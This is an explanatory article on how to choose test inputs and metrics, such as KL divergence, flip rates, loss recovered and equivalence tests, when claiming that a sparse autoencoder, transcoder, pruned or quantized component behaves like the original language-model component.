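# Choosing test inputs for claims that a replacement neural network component is equivalent to the original

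## What it means to replace a component and call it equivalent

A neural network is a chain of components whose weights are learned in training. Researchers and engineers often replace one component of a trained network with another that needs less computation or is easier for people to understand, then claim that the network still behaves the same way. They nearly always test this claim by running both versions on a finite set of inputs and comparing the outputs, so the choice of inputs determines how broad a claim the evidence can support. Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind chat assistants.

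### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, summarize in two equations. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on each position alone: it spreads the vector over a wide row of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result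 back to the original width. Both blocks add their output to the running vector and overwrite nothing:

x_mid = x + attention(x and earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector is called the residual stream, and any vector computed inside the network on a given input is called an activation. Blocks only add to this stream, so an error in one block's output becomes part of every later block's input.

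### Splicing

The original model is the network before anyone replaces a part. To splice is to run it with a replacement component in place of one of its own, so that the replacement's output feeds the later layers. For one component and one input the procedure is:

1. Run the original model and record its output.
2. Run it again up to the component, where an activation h arrives. The original component would map h to c(h).
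3. Compute r(h) with the replacement component and pass that on.
4. Let the later layers run on r(h), and record the output of this spliced model.
5. Compare the two outputs.

The difference c(h) − r(h) is the error term for a single input. A replacement can have a tiny error term on a news article and a large one on a page of source code.

### What people put in, and why

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, and researchers hope that the learned directions are easier to name. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form. An encoder computes strengths f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) for a dictionary with many more directions than the vector has dimensions, and a decoder returns x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training minimizes ‖x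 − x̂‖² plus λ times a penalty on the active directions. For a given method and dictionary size, fewer active directions usually mean a worse reconstruction. An SAE is therefore inexact by design, and no one can credibly claim that it leaves the network exactly unchanged. In the notation above, the original component is the identity function, c(h) = h, and the SAE is a lossy approximation of it.

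A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can stand in for the block's computation. Its training loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity and faithfulness. The transcoder learns from the activations of a frozen language model on up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Those tokens are still a sample from some particular source.

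Replacements that each pass a test alone may still fail together, because each layer receives activations that earlier replacements have already disturbed, and the errors can compound. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to all the later MLP outputs. They had trained it only on activations from the original model. With their largest transcoder, the spliced model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To leave out trivial tokens, they kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is probably lower than it would be on unfiltered text.

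The same team also built a version that matches the original exactly on one fixed prompt by recording the error terms, adding them back, and freezing the attention patterns and normalization factors. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, did much the same in an image-generation model. The match follows from the identity r(h) + [c(h) − r(h)] = c(h), so it would hold even for a replacement that returned random numbers. Readers of a claim of perfect agreement should check whether the run included the error terms.

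Other simplifications apply to attention. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the vectors that determine which positions an attention block attends to. It either projects them onto a few main directions (a low-rank simplification) or replaces each with the nearest of a set of cluster centres. It computes the directions and cluster centres from 1,000 training sequences. In a further variant, the block attends only to the highest-scoring position, a rule that needs no data.

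A circuit is a more drastic replacement. It is a small subgraph of the network that, according to the researchers who found it, performs most of the computation for one task. To test it, researchers keep the subgraph and ablate everything else, setting the rest to zero or to some uninformative value. They don't expect what remains to perform unrelated tasks.

Engineers who want to save compute have their own kinds. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, quantization stores weights with fewer bits, and distillation trains a new network, usually a smaller one, on the output probabilities of the old. These look less dependent on data than an SAE does, but the dependence is there. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, write the pruned weight matrix as W + ΔW, so that the error on a layer input x is ΔW x. Its expected squared size is

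E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ), with Σ = E[x xᵀ].

Σ describes which directions the layer's inputs tend to take. Deleting a weight changes the layer's output little if the inputs rarely point in the direction that weight acts on. Σ depends on the population of inputs, so the same pruned layer can be close to the original on one kind of text and far from it on another. Two of the three pruning methods that Gupte and colleagues compare also use data to choose which weights to drop. In their experiments, the data are 128 samples of web text.

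The purpose of a replacement determines whether results are carried from the original model to the spliced one or the other way. Someone who compresses a model has tested the original and wants those results to hold for the spliced model. Someone who wants to understand or audit a model studies the replacement, because it is the readable one, and wants the findings to hold for the original. Friedman and colleagues describe the hope that a simplified model will help people anticipate failures and unsafe behaviour in unfamiliar situations. For that, an auditor needs the two models to agree on precisely the inputs that nobody has tried yet. Sometimes both inferences occur at once, as when a company trains SAEs on a full model, ships a pruned one, and wants its earlier analysis to remain valid.

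### Two levels of comparison

One can compare the component's output or the model's output.

The usual measure of error at the component's output is the mean squared error, the average of ‖c(h) − r(h)‖², where c(h) is the original's output and r(h) is the replacement's. Its scale depends on the layer, because activations tend to grow in later layers, so researchers often divide it by the variance of c(h) and report the fraction of variance unexplained. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two outputs, so a replacement that always returned half of c(h) would score a perfect 1.

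At the model's output, the most common measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions. If the original model gives token i the probability p(i) and the spliced model gives it q(i), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(i) · ln( p(i) / q(i) ).

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Original p | Spliced q | p · ln(p/q) |
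|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.108 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.081 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.027 |

The order of the arguments matters, and KL(Q‖P) is 0.029 here. With the original model first, the divergence rises when the spliced model gives almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the original. If q were 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, that divergence would rise to 0.37, almost all of it from "floor".

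A coarser test checks whether both models rank the same token first. An even coarser one checks whether they reach the same decision, such as picking the same multiple-choice letter or making the same choice to answer or refuse a harmful request. Neither result tracks KL divergence closely. In the table, "mat" remains the top token at a divergence of 0.027. But if the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, and the splice swaps the first two values, the top token changes at a divergence of only 0.001. A flip is an input on which the two models give different answers, regardless of which is right. Work on SAEs also reports loss recovered, which *SAEBench* (2025) lists among the traditional metrics. Deleting a component raises the loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that the replacement removes.

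Replacements can rank differently by component error than by their effect on the model's output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each MLP block and passed the result through a trained linear correction. On Google's open model Gemma 3 4B and several others, this gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders did, but a substantially higher fraction of variance unexplained. Some of the advantage in KL divergence may come from training, since the correction was trained partly on KL divergence itself and on the same web corpus used for the evaluation, whereas the usual transcoder loss rewards only reconstruction. Even without that advantage, the two rankings could differ, because later layers depend on some directions of c(h) much more than others, so a small error in one direction can change the answer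 while a large error in another has almost no effect. Component error is useful for locating a problem, but a claim about behaviour needs to be tested on the model's output.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Write M for the original model, M′ for the spliced model, d(x) for their divergence on input x, and D for the test distribution, the population from which the test inputs come. Authors use "equivalent", "faithful" or "behaves the same" for at least four different conditions:

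- Equal on every input: M′(x) = M(x) for all x.
- Close on average: the mean of d(x) over D is at most some tolerance.
- Close on all but a stated share of inputs: d(x) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ when x comes from D.
- Equal in one behaviour: M′ and M make the same decision of one kind, such as which bracket to close, on the inputs where that decision arises.

The clearest terms for different kinds of equivalence come from computer security. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who query a model and build a copy from its answers. It calls the copy functionally equivalent if it returns the same output as the original on every possible input. Fidelity, a weaker standard, is the probability that the two models' outputs count as similar under a chosen similarity function, for an input drawn from a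 chosen distribution. The paper uses agreement on the top label as its similarity function. A functionally equivalent copy has a fidelity of 1 for every distribution and similarity function, but a copy with a fidelity of 1 for one distribution may still differ from the original on inputs outside it.

Exact equality occurs mostly among rewrites of a single function. In a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity (which sets negative numbers to zero), one can double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it, and every output stays the same. For two arbitrary networks, Jagielski and colleagues show that testing functional equivalence is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. They also construct small networks that return something other than zero on only a tiny fraction of inputs. With 8-bit inputs and a hidden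 layer of 12 neurons, that fraction can be as low as one in 4.3 billion, and random testing would almost surely miss it. Agreement on a sample therefore cannot by itself rule out such differences, though these constructed cases don't show that ordinary replacements have them.

Most papers on SAEs and transcoders report how close the replacement is to the original on average. This average takes little compute to estimate, but it is easy to misread. If 999 prompts have a divergence of 0.001 and one has a divergence of 5, the mean is 0.006, and a reader who sees only the mean will not suspect that one prompt has a large divergence.

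*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) formally defines closeness on all but a stated share of inputs. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for x drawn from S. The paper's results show why a claim should state both ε and δ. For a toy network with 210 parameters, the copy made by an earlier extraction method stayed within about 0.0008 of the original on all but one input in a billion, but the error bound over all inputs was about 0.095, some 120 times larger. S was also easy to define in that paper, as every input whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. Prompts have no such natural range, and strings of random tokens are mostly gibberish, so for a language model somebody has to decide what S contains and how often each kind of input appears.

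Requiring a replacement to match the original in only one behaviour allows everything outside that behaviour to change. It can still be a stricter test than a low average divergence over web text. Requests for help with a crime, for example, make up a very small part of the web, so a model's answers to them could change a lot with little effect on the average.

Equal benchmark scores satisfy none of the four conditions. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish task accuracy from fidelity because a faithful copy must reproduce the original's mistakes, which an accurate copy need not do. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly can disagree on up to 40 of them.

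All four conditions concern outputs, but someone who replaces a component to understand a model usually wants more than matching outputs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even their error-corrected model, which gives the same output as the original on the prompt it was built for, may use a different mechanism. To check, they perturb both models in the same way and compare the responses.

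## Stating the claim before choosing the inputs

A tester who gathers inputs first usually ends up with a claim about whatever text was at hand. It is better to write the claim down first, because a complete claim determines which inputs count as evidence for it. It has five parts:

1. The parts of the network that change together, and anything else that differs between the two runs.
2. The test distribution.
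3. The divergence measure.
4. The tolerance ε, the largest divergence that still counts as "the same".
5. The share δ of inputs that may exceed the tolerance.

A complete claim might read: "With transcoders in place of the MLP blocks in layers 10 to 14, and no error terms, the mean KL divergence per token stays below 0.05 on at least 99% of English customer-support chats." Extending it to Python code or to layers 10 to 20 would require a new claim and a new test. In small toy networks, the error tolerance and the allowed share of exceptions can both be zero. *How far can observation take us* requires exact equality on every input in a stated domain, which leaves the domain as the main thing to choose.

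When someone repeats a claim, they can easily leave out part of it. The 50% agreement that Ameisen and colleagues measured applies only to their filtered set of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports the figure as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a public text collection. It doesn't mention the filter, so the same figure now describes a different population of prompts.

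### Three claims and the inputs they need

**"This transcoder explains how the model does addition."** The tester first has to decide what "addition" covers. Ameisen and colleagues used every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99. That makes 10,000 prompts, few enough to run them all, so there is no sampling error and δ can be zero. The result applies only to sums in that format, not to three-digit numbers or sums written in words. Even the prefix matters, as the team added "calc:" because their 18-layer model did much better with it. The model gets 98.6% of the sums right, and the 140 or so it gets wrong are worth testing separately, since an explanation of this model should also reproduce its mistakes.

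The full grid also corrected misinterpretations. The team had concluded from ordinary text examples alone that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

The word "how" also makes this a claim about mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the true computation is known. The transcoders turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits, and the behaviour still matched. To detect a substitution like that, the tester needs to pair prompts with internal changes and check whether the original responds as the explanation predicts. More addition prompts alone would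 not expose it. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36+59, it answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and the ones digit became that of 9+9, which fits their account. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, but it gave 91, and they caution against reading too much into the exact digits.

**"This cheaper layer can be deployed."** The population is the requests the product will receive, with the product's own system prompt and its usual mix of languages and lengths. The tester should run the model exactly as it will ship, with every cheaper layer in place and in the same numeric format. The run should not include error terms, because computing them requires running the original component, which cancels the saving.

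A deployed model also takes its own output as input, so one different token early in an answer can change everything after it. Agreement on fixed text is therefore not enough. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, swapped its MLP blocks for those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and trained small transcoders ("adapters") to supply the difference. On 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model, the best spliced model's top token differed from the reasoning model's 9.2% of the time. They then had the spliced models write their own answers to mathematics and science questions. Response lengths matched the reasoning model's, from about 4,000 tokens on one benchmark to 13,000 on another, but the spliced models typically recovered only 50–90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. Hu and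 colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in training data, but it would matter to a company deciding whether to deploy, whatever its cause.

Equivalence matters when something depends on the original model's behaviour, such as a safety evaluation that nobody plans to repeat. Otherwise, deployment may not require it, since few users will object if the spliced model corrects some of the original's mistakes.

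If the claim is that an audit run on the spliced model holds for the original, the test inputs must come from the population that the audit's conclusion is about. If the auditor concludes that the model won't help write malware, the test inputs must include malware requests, some of them disguised, and agreement on web text is nearly irrelevant. The replacement may do worst on these requests. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for a macro that steals passwords. On the scrambled tokens, almost everything in their graph was an error term, so they could not find where the refusal came from. They think this is unsurprising because such a prompt looks little like the typical text a transcoder is trained on.

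The direction of a flip also matters. If the spliced model refuses and the original complies, the audit gives false reassurance. The opposite flip causes a false alarm, which checking the original would expose. An auditor should therefore set a much lower limit on flips of the first kind and report the two kinds separately.

### When the error term is added back

Ameisen and colleagues built two spliced models. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the uncorrected one the full replacement model and the one corrected for a single prompt the local replacement model.

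Suppose someone records the error term on a prompt where the component receives h₀, and then uses the corrected component on a prompt where it receives h₁. Its output is

r(h₁) + [c(h₀) − r(h₀)].

This is exact when h₁ = h₀. Otherwise it differs from c(h₁) by the difference between the two error terms, which can be larger than the uncorrected error. Recording a new error term for every prompt avoids this discrepancy, but then matching the original output depends on running the original component each time. In both cases, agreement on the recorded prompt doesn't show how the replacement would do on another.

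Mazur and colleagues tested transcoders with and without corrections in an image-generation model, using 512 prompts. They compared the final latents, the compressed images that a decoder turns into pixels. When transcoders replaced 32 MLP blocks without error terms, the latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original's, and the generated images kept the overall composition but lost fine detail. With error terms and frozen attention, the similarity was between 0.985 and 1.000. The comparison is a little uneven because they applied the corrected version to one of the four image-generation steps at a time and the uncorrected one to all four. Still, someone who saw only the higher numbers would badly overestimate how well the transcoders alone reproduce the original model's output.

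Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the local model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and less accurate farther from it. Freezing attention also limits what the local model can explain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the important step is attention to the correct option, which their graph doesn't explain.

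Newer agreement figures are much higher, but it is hard to tell whether they measure the same thing. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen-3 models with transcoders in place of their MLP blocks kept the same top token on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, or all but two to four of the 150 prompts per model. They don't state alongside these figures whether the error terms were on, and their tracing method uses them. The prompts are also narrow, since each asks for one memory operation and ends partway through a structured answer. Comparing 98.7% with the earlier 50% therefore doesn't show that transcoders have nearly closed the gap.

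### Replacing many layers is a different claim

Suppose a tester checks 20 replacements one at a time and each passes. In each test, the replacement received activations from the original model. With all 20 in place, only the first replacement still receives activations computed entirely by the original model's components.

Let h be the residual stream entering an MLP block in the original model, ĥ the stream at the same place in the spliced model, and e = h − ĥ the error so far. Leaving attention aside, the error after the block is

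e_next = e + [c(h) − c(ĥ)] + [c(ĥ) − r(ĥ)].

The first bracket is the original block's response to a disturbed input, which can enlarge or shrink the error. The second is the replacement's error on that same input. A one-at-a-time test measures c(h) − r(h), so it can't show the replacement's error at ĥ. Even on ordinary sentences, later replacements may receive activations unlike any in their training data, as Ameisen and colleagues note of their full replacement model.

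Training the replacements inside the spliced model can reduce the problem. Hu and colleagues trained their adapters this way, so each one learned from the disturbed activations it would later receive. But when replacements are trained jointly, later ones may learn to cancel the errors of earlier ones and do badly alone. To prevent this, they added a "bridging" loss, which feeds activations from one model into the remaining layers of the other and penalizes the divergence. Replacing some of the layers then always caused less divergence than replacing all 28. Without the bridging loss, activation errors stayed low, but divergence under partial replacement rose substantially.

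So neither test can substitute for the other. With 28 layers there are 2²⁸ combinations, about 268 million, which is too many to test. The tester should run the combination specified in the claim, and add single-layer runs if they help locate a failure.

### Choosing a tolerance

A KL divergence of 0.05 means little without a scale. Two measurements on the test inputs provide one.

The floor is how much the original differs from itself when it runs again, in another numeric format or with different software. Computers round as they add, so summing the same numbers in another order can change the result. Mazur and colleagues saw this in their error-corrected model, which should have been exact. The final latents had a mean squared error of 0.025 when they used it for the first of the four image-generation steps, and 0.00008 when they used it for the last. Each later step can amplify an early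 rounding difference. If the tolerance is below the floor, the original model itself would fail the test. If the claim is about randomly sampled text, the floor should also include how often two samples from the original disagree.

The ceiling is the divergence after deleting the component, for instance by setting its output to zero. If deletion hardly changes the model's output on the chosen inputs, the model barely uses the component on them, and almost any replacement would pass. A tester who wants to make a claim about addition should therefore delete the component on the addition prompts before trying the transcoder on them.

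In Hu and colleagues' results, the top token differed from the original's at 28.5% of positions without the adapters. The sparsest adapters reduced this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the MLP blocks directly, with no sparsity requirement, reduced it to 8.5%. The densest adapter thus achieves about 96% of the reduction that direct fine-tuning does, which is impressive for a sparse, readable component, but it still changes the top token at about one position in eleven. The 8.5% estimates what training on their data could achieve, so it is a fair standard for grading the method, but it can't be used to decide how much difference is acceptable to a user.

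The tolerance has to come from the purpose of the claim. A company might allow as much divergence as it already accepts between two numeric formats of the same model. An auditor would do better to state the tolerance as a number of changed decisions, such as how many refusals may flip. Either should set the tolerance before seeing results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that the replacement meets.

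### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two models don't differ and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With few or noisy inputs, the data rarely do, so testing very little makes a result of "no significant difference" more likely.

Two one-sided tests reverse the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the average difference is at least as large as the tolerance ε. One test must rule out a difference of −ε or lower, and the other must rule out a difference of +ε or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence within ε. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely between −ε and +ε. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic medicine is equivalent to the original.

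Take the change in loss per prompt, spliced minus original, with a tolerance of 0.02. Suppose the average change is 0.015 and the standard deviation across prompts is 0.10, first with 25 prompts and then with 2,500:

| | 25 prompts | 2,500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary test of "no difference" | p ≈ 0.46 | p < 0.001 |
| Test against −0.02 or lower | p ≈ 0.046 | p < 0.001 |
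| Test against +0.02 or higher | p ≈ 0.40 | p ≈ 0.006 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.019 to 0.049 | 0.012 to 0.018 |

With 25 prompts, the ordinary test shows no significant difference, but the true change could be more than twice the tolerance. With 2,500 prompts, the difference is highly significant, but the two one-sided tests show that it is small enough to accept.

The method as described suits quantities that can go up or down, such as loss or the refusal rate. Changes in opposite directions cancel, so the average change can be near zero even when there are many flips. KL divergence and the flip rate can't be negative, so there is no cancellation and only the upper test is needed. These tests all concern averages. To support the fifth part of the claim, the tester counts the inputs whose divergence exceeds ε and tests whether their true share could be as high as δ. A smaller δ requires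 more inputs.

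## Testing on ordinary text

Most tests of replacement components start with ordinary text because it is the easiest input to sample. The tester runs both models on text of the same kind as the replacement's training data but not used in training. At each position, both models receive the true preceding text (teacher forcing), so their inputs are identical even when their predictions differ. The loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers average this loss over all positions and report it in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss.

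### Loss recovered

Researchers often turn the losses into a single score:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_spliced) / (L_deleted − L_original)

L_deleted is the loss after setting the component's output to zero. A replacement that leaves the loss unchanged scores 1, and one that does no better than deletion scores 0.

The score makes a replacement look better than it is when deleting the original component raises the loss greatly. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), an SAE in the middle of a small chat model recovered 96.18% of the loss, but splicing it in still added 0.390 nats. That increase multiplies perplexity by e^0.390 ≈ 1.48, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about a third.

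The 0.390-nat increase in loss is the 3.82% that the SAE fails to recover, so deletion must raise the loss by 0.390 / 0.0382 ≈ 10.2 nats. This SAE sits in the residual stream, and setting that stream to zero discards everything the earlier layers computed. The score therefore compares the SAE with something close to blind guessing. A model that gave equal probability to each of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of this model's vocabulary, would have a loss of 11.9 nats.

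Deletion also raises the loss by different amounts in different models, which can make loss-recovered scores misleading to compare. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on a chat model and another on its base model, using the same text and settings. On the Pile, the two SAEs added nearly the same loss, 0.280 nats for the chat model and 0.274 for the base model. But they scored 97.11% and 98.07%, so the share of loss not recovered was a third smaller for the base model. Almost all of that gap comes from the score's denominator, the loss added by deletion, which was about 9.7 nats in the chat model and 14.2 in the base model. A tester who reports loss recovered should also report the loss added by the replacement, in nats.

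### Putting the added loss on a scale

Added loss is less misleading than the percentage, but few people know whether 0.3 nats is a lot. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed converting it into training compute. A language model's loss falls fairly regularly as training compute increases, so one can look up how much compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one. When they spliced an SAE with 16 million learned directions into GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the SAE had recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula.

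A small rise in loss can correspond to such a large drop in compute because loss changes slowly with compute. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Cutting compute tenfold then raises the loss by only 12%, for example from 2.00 to 2.24 nats. Converting loss to compute makes the damage easier to grasp, but it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which few testers outside large laboratories have. Also, a damaged strong model and an intact weaker one may fail on quite different inputs even if their losses are equal.

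Another way to judge the size of an error's effect is to compare it with the effect of an equally large error in a random direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, did this for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and separately with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points.

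The random errors in this comparison are probably too harmless to be a fair baseline. A reader of Gurnee's post objected that the model ignores most directions in activation space, so a random error mostly falls where it does no harm. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that follow-up work found the effect disappears with a different random baseline. The objection seems right about the baseline. An SAE tries to reproduce the directions the model uses, so its errors unsurprisingly fall in those directions too. The factor of 2 to 4 therefore shouldn't be used as a pass mark.

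*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly struggle on the same contexts as smaller ones. A tester can therefore keep the passages on which one SAE did badly and run the next one on them. Those passages belong in a separate stratum, because mixing them into a random sample would bias the average.

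### Changes that cancel out

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next. Suppose that token was "river", and the original model gave "river" 0.3 and "road" 0.6. If the spliced model gives "river" 0.3 and "fence" 0.6, the loss is the same, though the top prediction has changed from "road" to "fence". Averaging the loss over positions also hides changes, because a higher probability at one position can offset a lower one elsewhere.

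Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, saw this second effect in quantized models. They plotted the change in each token's log-probability on a Wikipedia test set, and the changes looked like symmetric noise around zero. Such noise leaves perplexity unchanged, however large it is, because the increases and decreases cancel. They recommend also reporting KL divergence, whose per-token values cannot cancel because they are never negative.

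Benchmark accuracy has the same weakness. Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes on seven question-answering tasks, mostly with Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits and left activations at 16, had negligibly few of these changes.

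It seems odd at first that errors should turn so many wrong answers into right ones. The explanation is that a model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. With a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the original's correct answers changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Take 1,000 questions of which the original gets 600 right, and suppose that half of the changed wrong answers land on the right option:

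| | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Right answers that become wrong (5.0% of 600) | 30 |
| Wrong answers that become right | 27 |
| Wrong answers that become other wrong answers | 26 |
| Net change in right answers | −3 |
| All changed answers | 83 |

Accuracy falls from 60.0% to 59.7%, but the model changes its answer to one question in twelve. Dutta and colleagues count only the first two rows as flips, leaving out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about them. Those changes matter just as much for a claim of equivalence, so they count as flips here too. Dutta and colleagues found that including them raised the count on multiple-choice tasks by a further 20–40%.

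The share of answers that flip depends heavily on the task, so testing on one benchmark isn't enough. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the larger models answered well, 2–4% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps of reasoning, 12–30% flipped.

### From divergence to flips

By 2026, KL divergence had become a common measure in compression research, usually averaged over tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models kept their baseline accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell roughly linearly. This suggests a threshold for preserving accuracy, but accuracy can stay level while individual answers change.

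To find out how many decisions a given divergence implies, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals. Here a flip means a change in the top token at one position. For small disturbances, the flip rate was close to

flip rate ≈ κ · √KL

with a factor κ that ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At a KL divergence of 0.01, this implies that between 1.3% and 5.7% of top tokens change. The same divergence can therefore describe a copy that departs from the original at one token in 77 or at one in 18.

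Most of the variation between texts comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. If every token has a divergence of 0.01, the average of the square roots is 0.1. If one token in 25 has a divergence of 0.25 and the others have none, the mean KL is still 0.01, but the average of the square roots is only 0.02. On GSM8K, as in the second case, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so the same mean KL corresponds to fewer flips than on natural text.

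Total variation avoids this problem. It is half the sum of |p(i) − q(i)| over the vocabulary, which is 0.10 for the "mat, sofa, floor" distributions in the opening section. Its average over tokens was close to the flip rate. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. Felicio also compared pairs of compressors that were measured on different models and texts and had flip rates differing by at least 10%. The compressor with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

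Total variation is no harder to compute than KL, so a tester may as well report both. But Felicio's copies were quantized, pruned, stripped of layers or perturbed with noise, and none contained an SAE or a transcoder. SAEs and transcoders may make more systematic errors, so the ratio needs checking on them before anyone uses it to estimate flips.

Some flips are caused by rounding. In the common 16-bit format, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities are rounded coarsely, and Felicio found exact ties for first place at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions. At a tie, a tiny change in the scores decides which token ranks first. When the replacement is very good, ties account for most of the flips, so the tester should compute the final scores in 32-bit precision or count ties separately.

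A long text also contains many positions where the next token is easy to predict, such as the last piece of a common word, and almost any replacement will agree with the original there. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a finding that high divergence tends to occur where the next token is uncertain. An average over all positions therefore depends partly on how predictable the text is. Reporting the uncertain positions separately, for instance those where the original gives its top token less than 80% probability, makes results on different texts easier to compare.

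### Choosing the text

The test text must be new to the replacement and to every step that tuned it. It is easy to forget the small calibration samples that many pruning and quantization methods use. Felicio calibrated four methods on passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and took two of the five test sets from the same portion of it. To check whether this distorted the results, Felicio repeated the calibration with a different web corpus, and the methods still followed much the same curve. Selecting a replacement by its test score also causes leakage. If someone trains ten SAEs and keeps the one that scores best on the test text, that score is no longer a fair estimate, and the chosen SAE should be tested again on fresh text.

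Text from the original model's training data doesn't give the replacement the same unfair advantage, because the replacement is compared with the original's output, not with the right answer. But the original may have memorized some passages and be unusually confident on them, which would make flips rarer than on new text. Testing on documents written after the original's training ended avoids this problem.

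Many licences, news stories and pieces of boilerplate appear on thousands of web pages, so a random split will put copies in both the test set and the training or calibration data. The tester should split by document, then search the test set for long runs of tokens that also occur in the training or calibration data, and remove the duplicates. Duplicates within the test set should also be removed, because a page that appears 50 times counts 50 times in the average.

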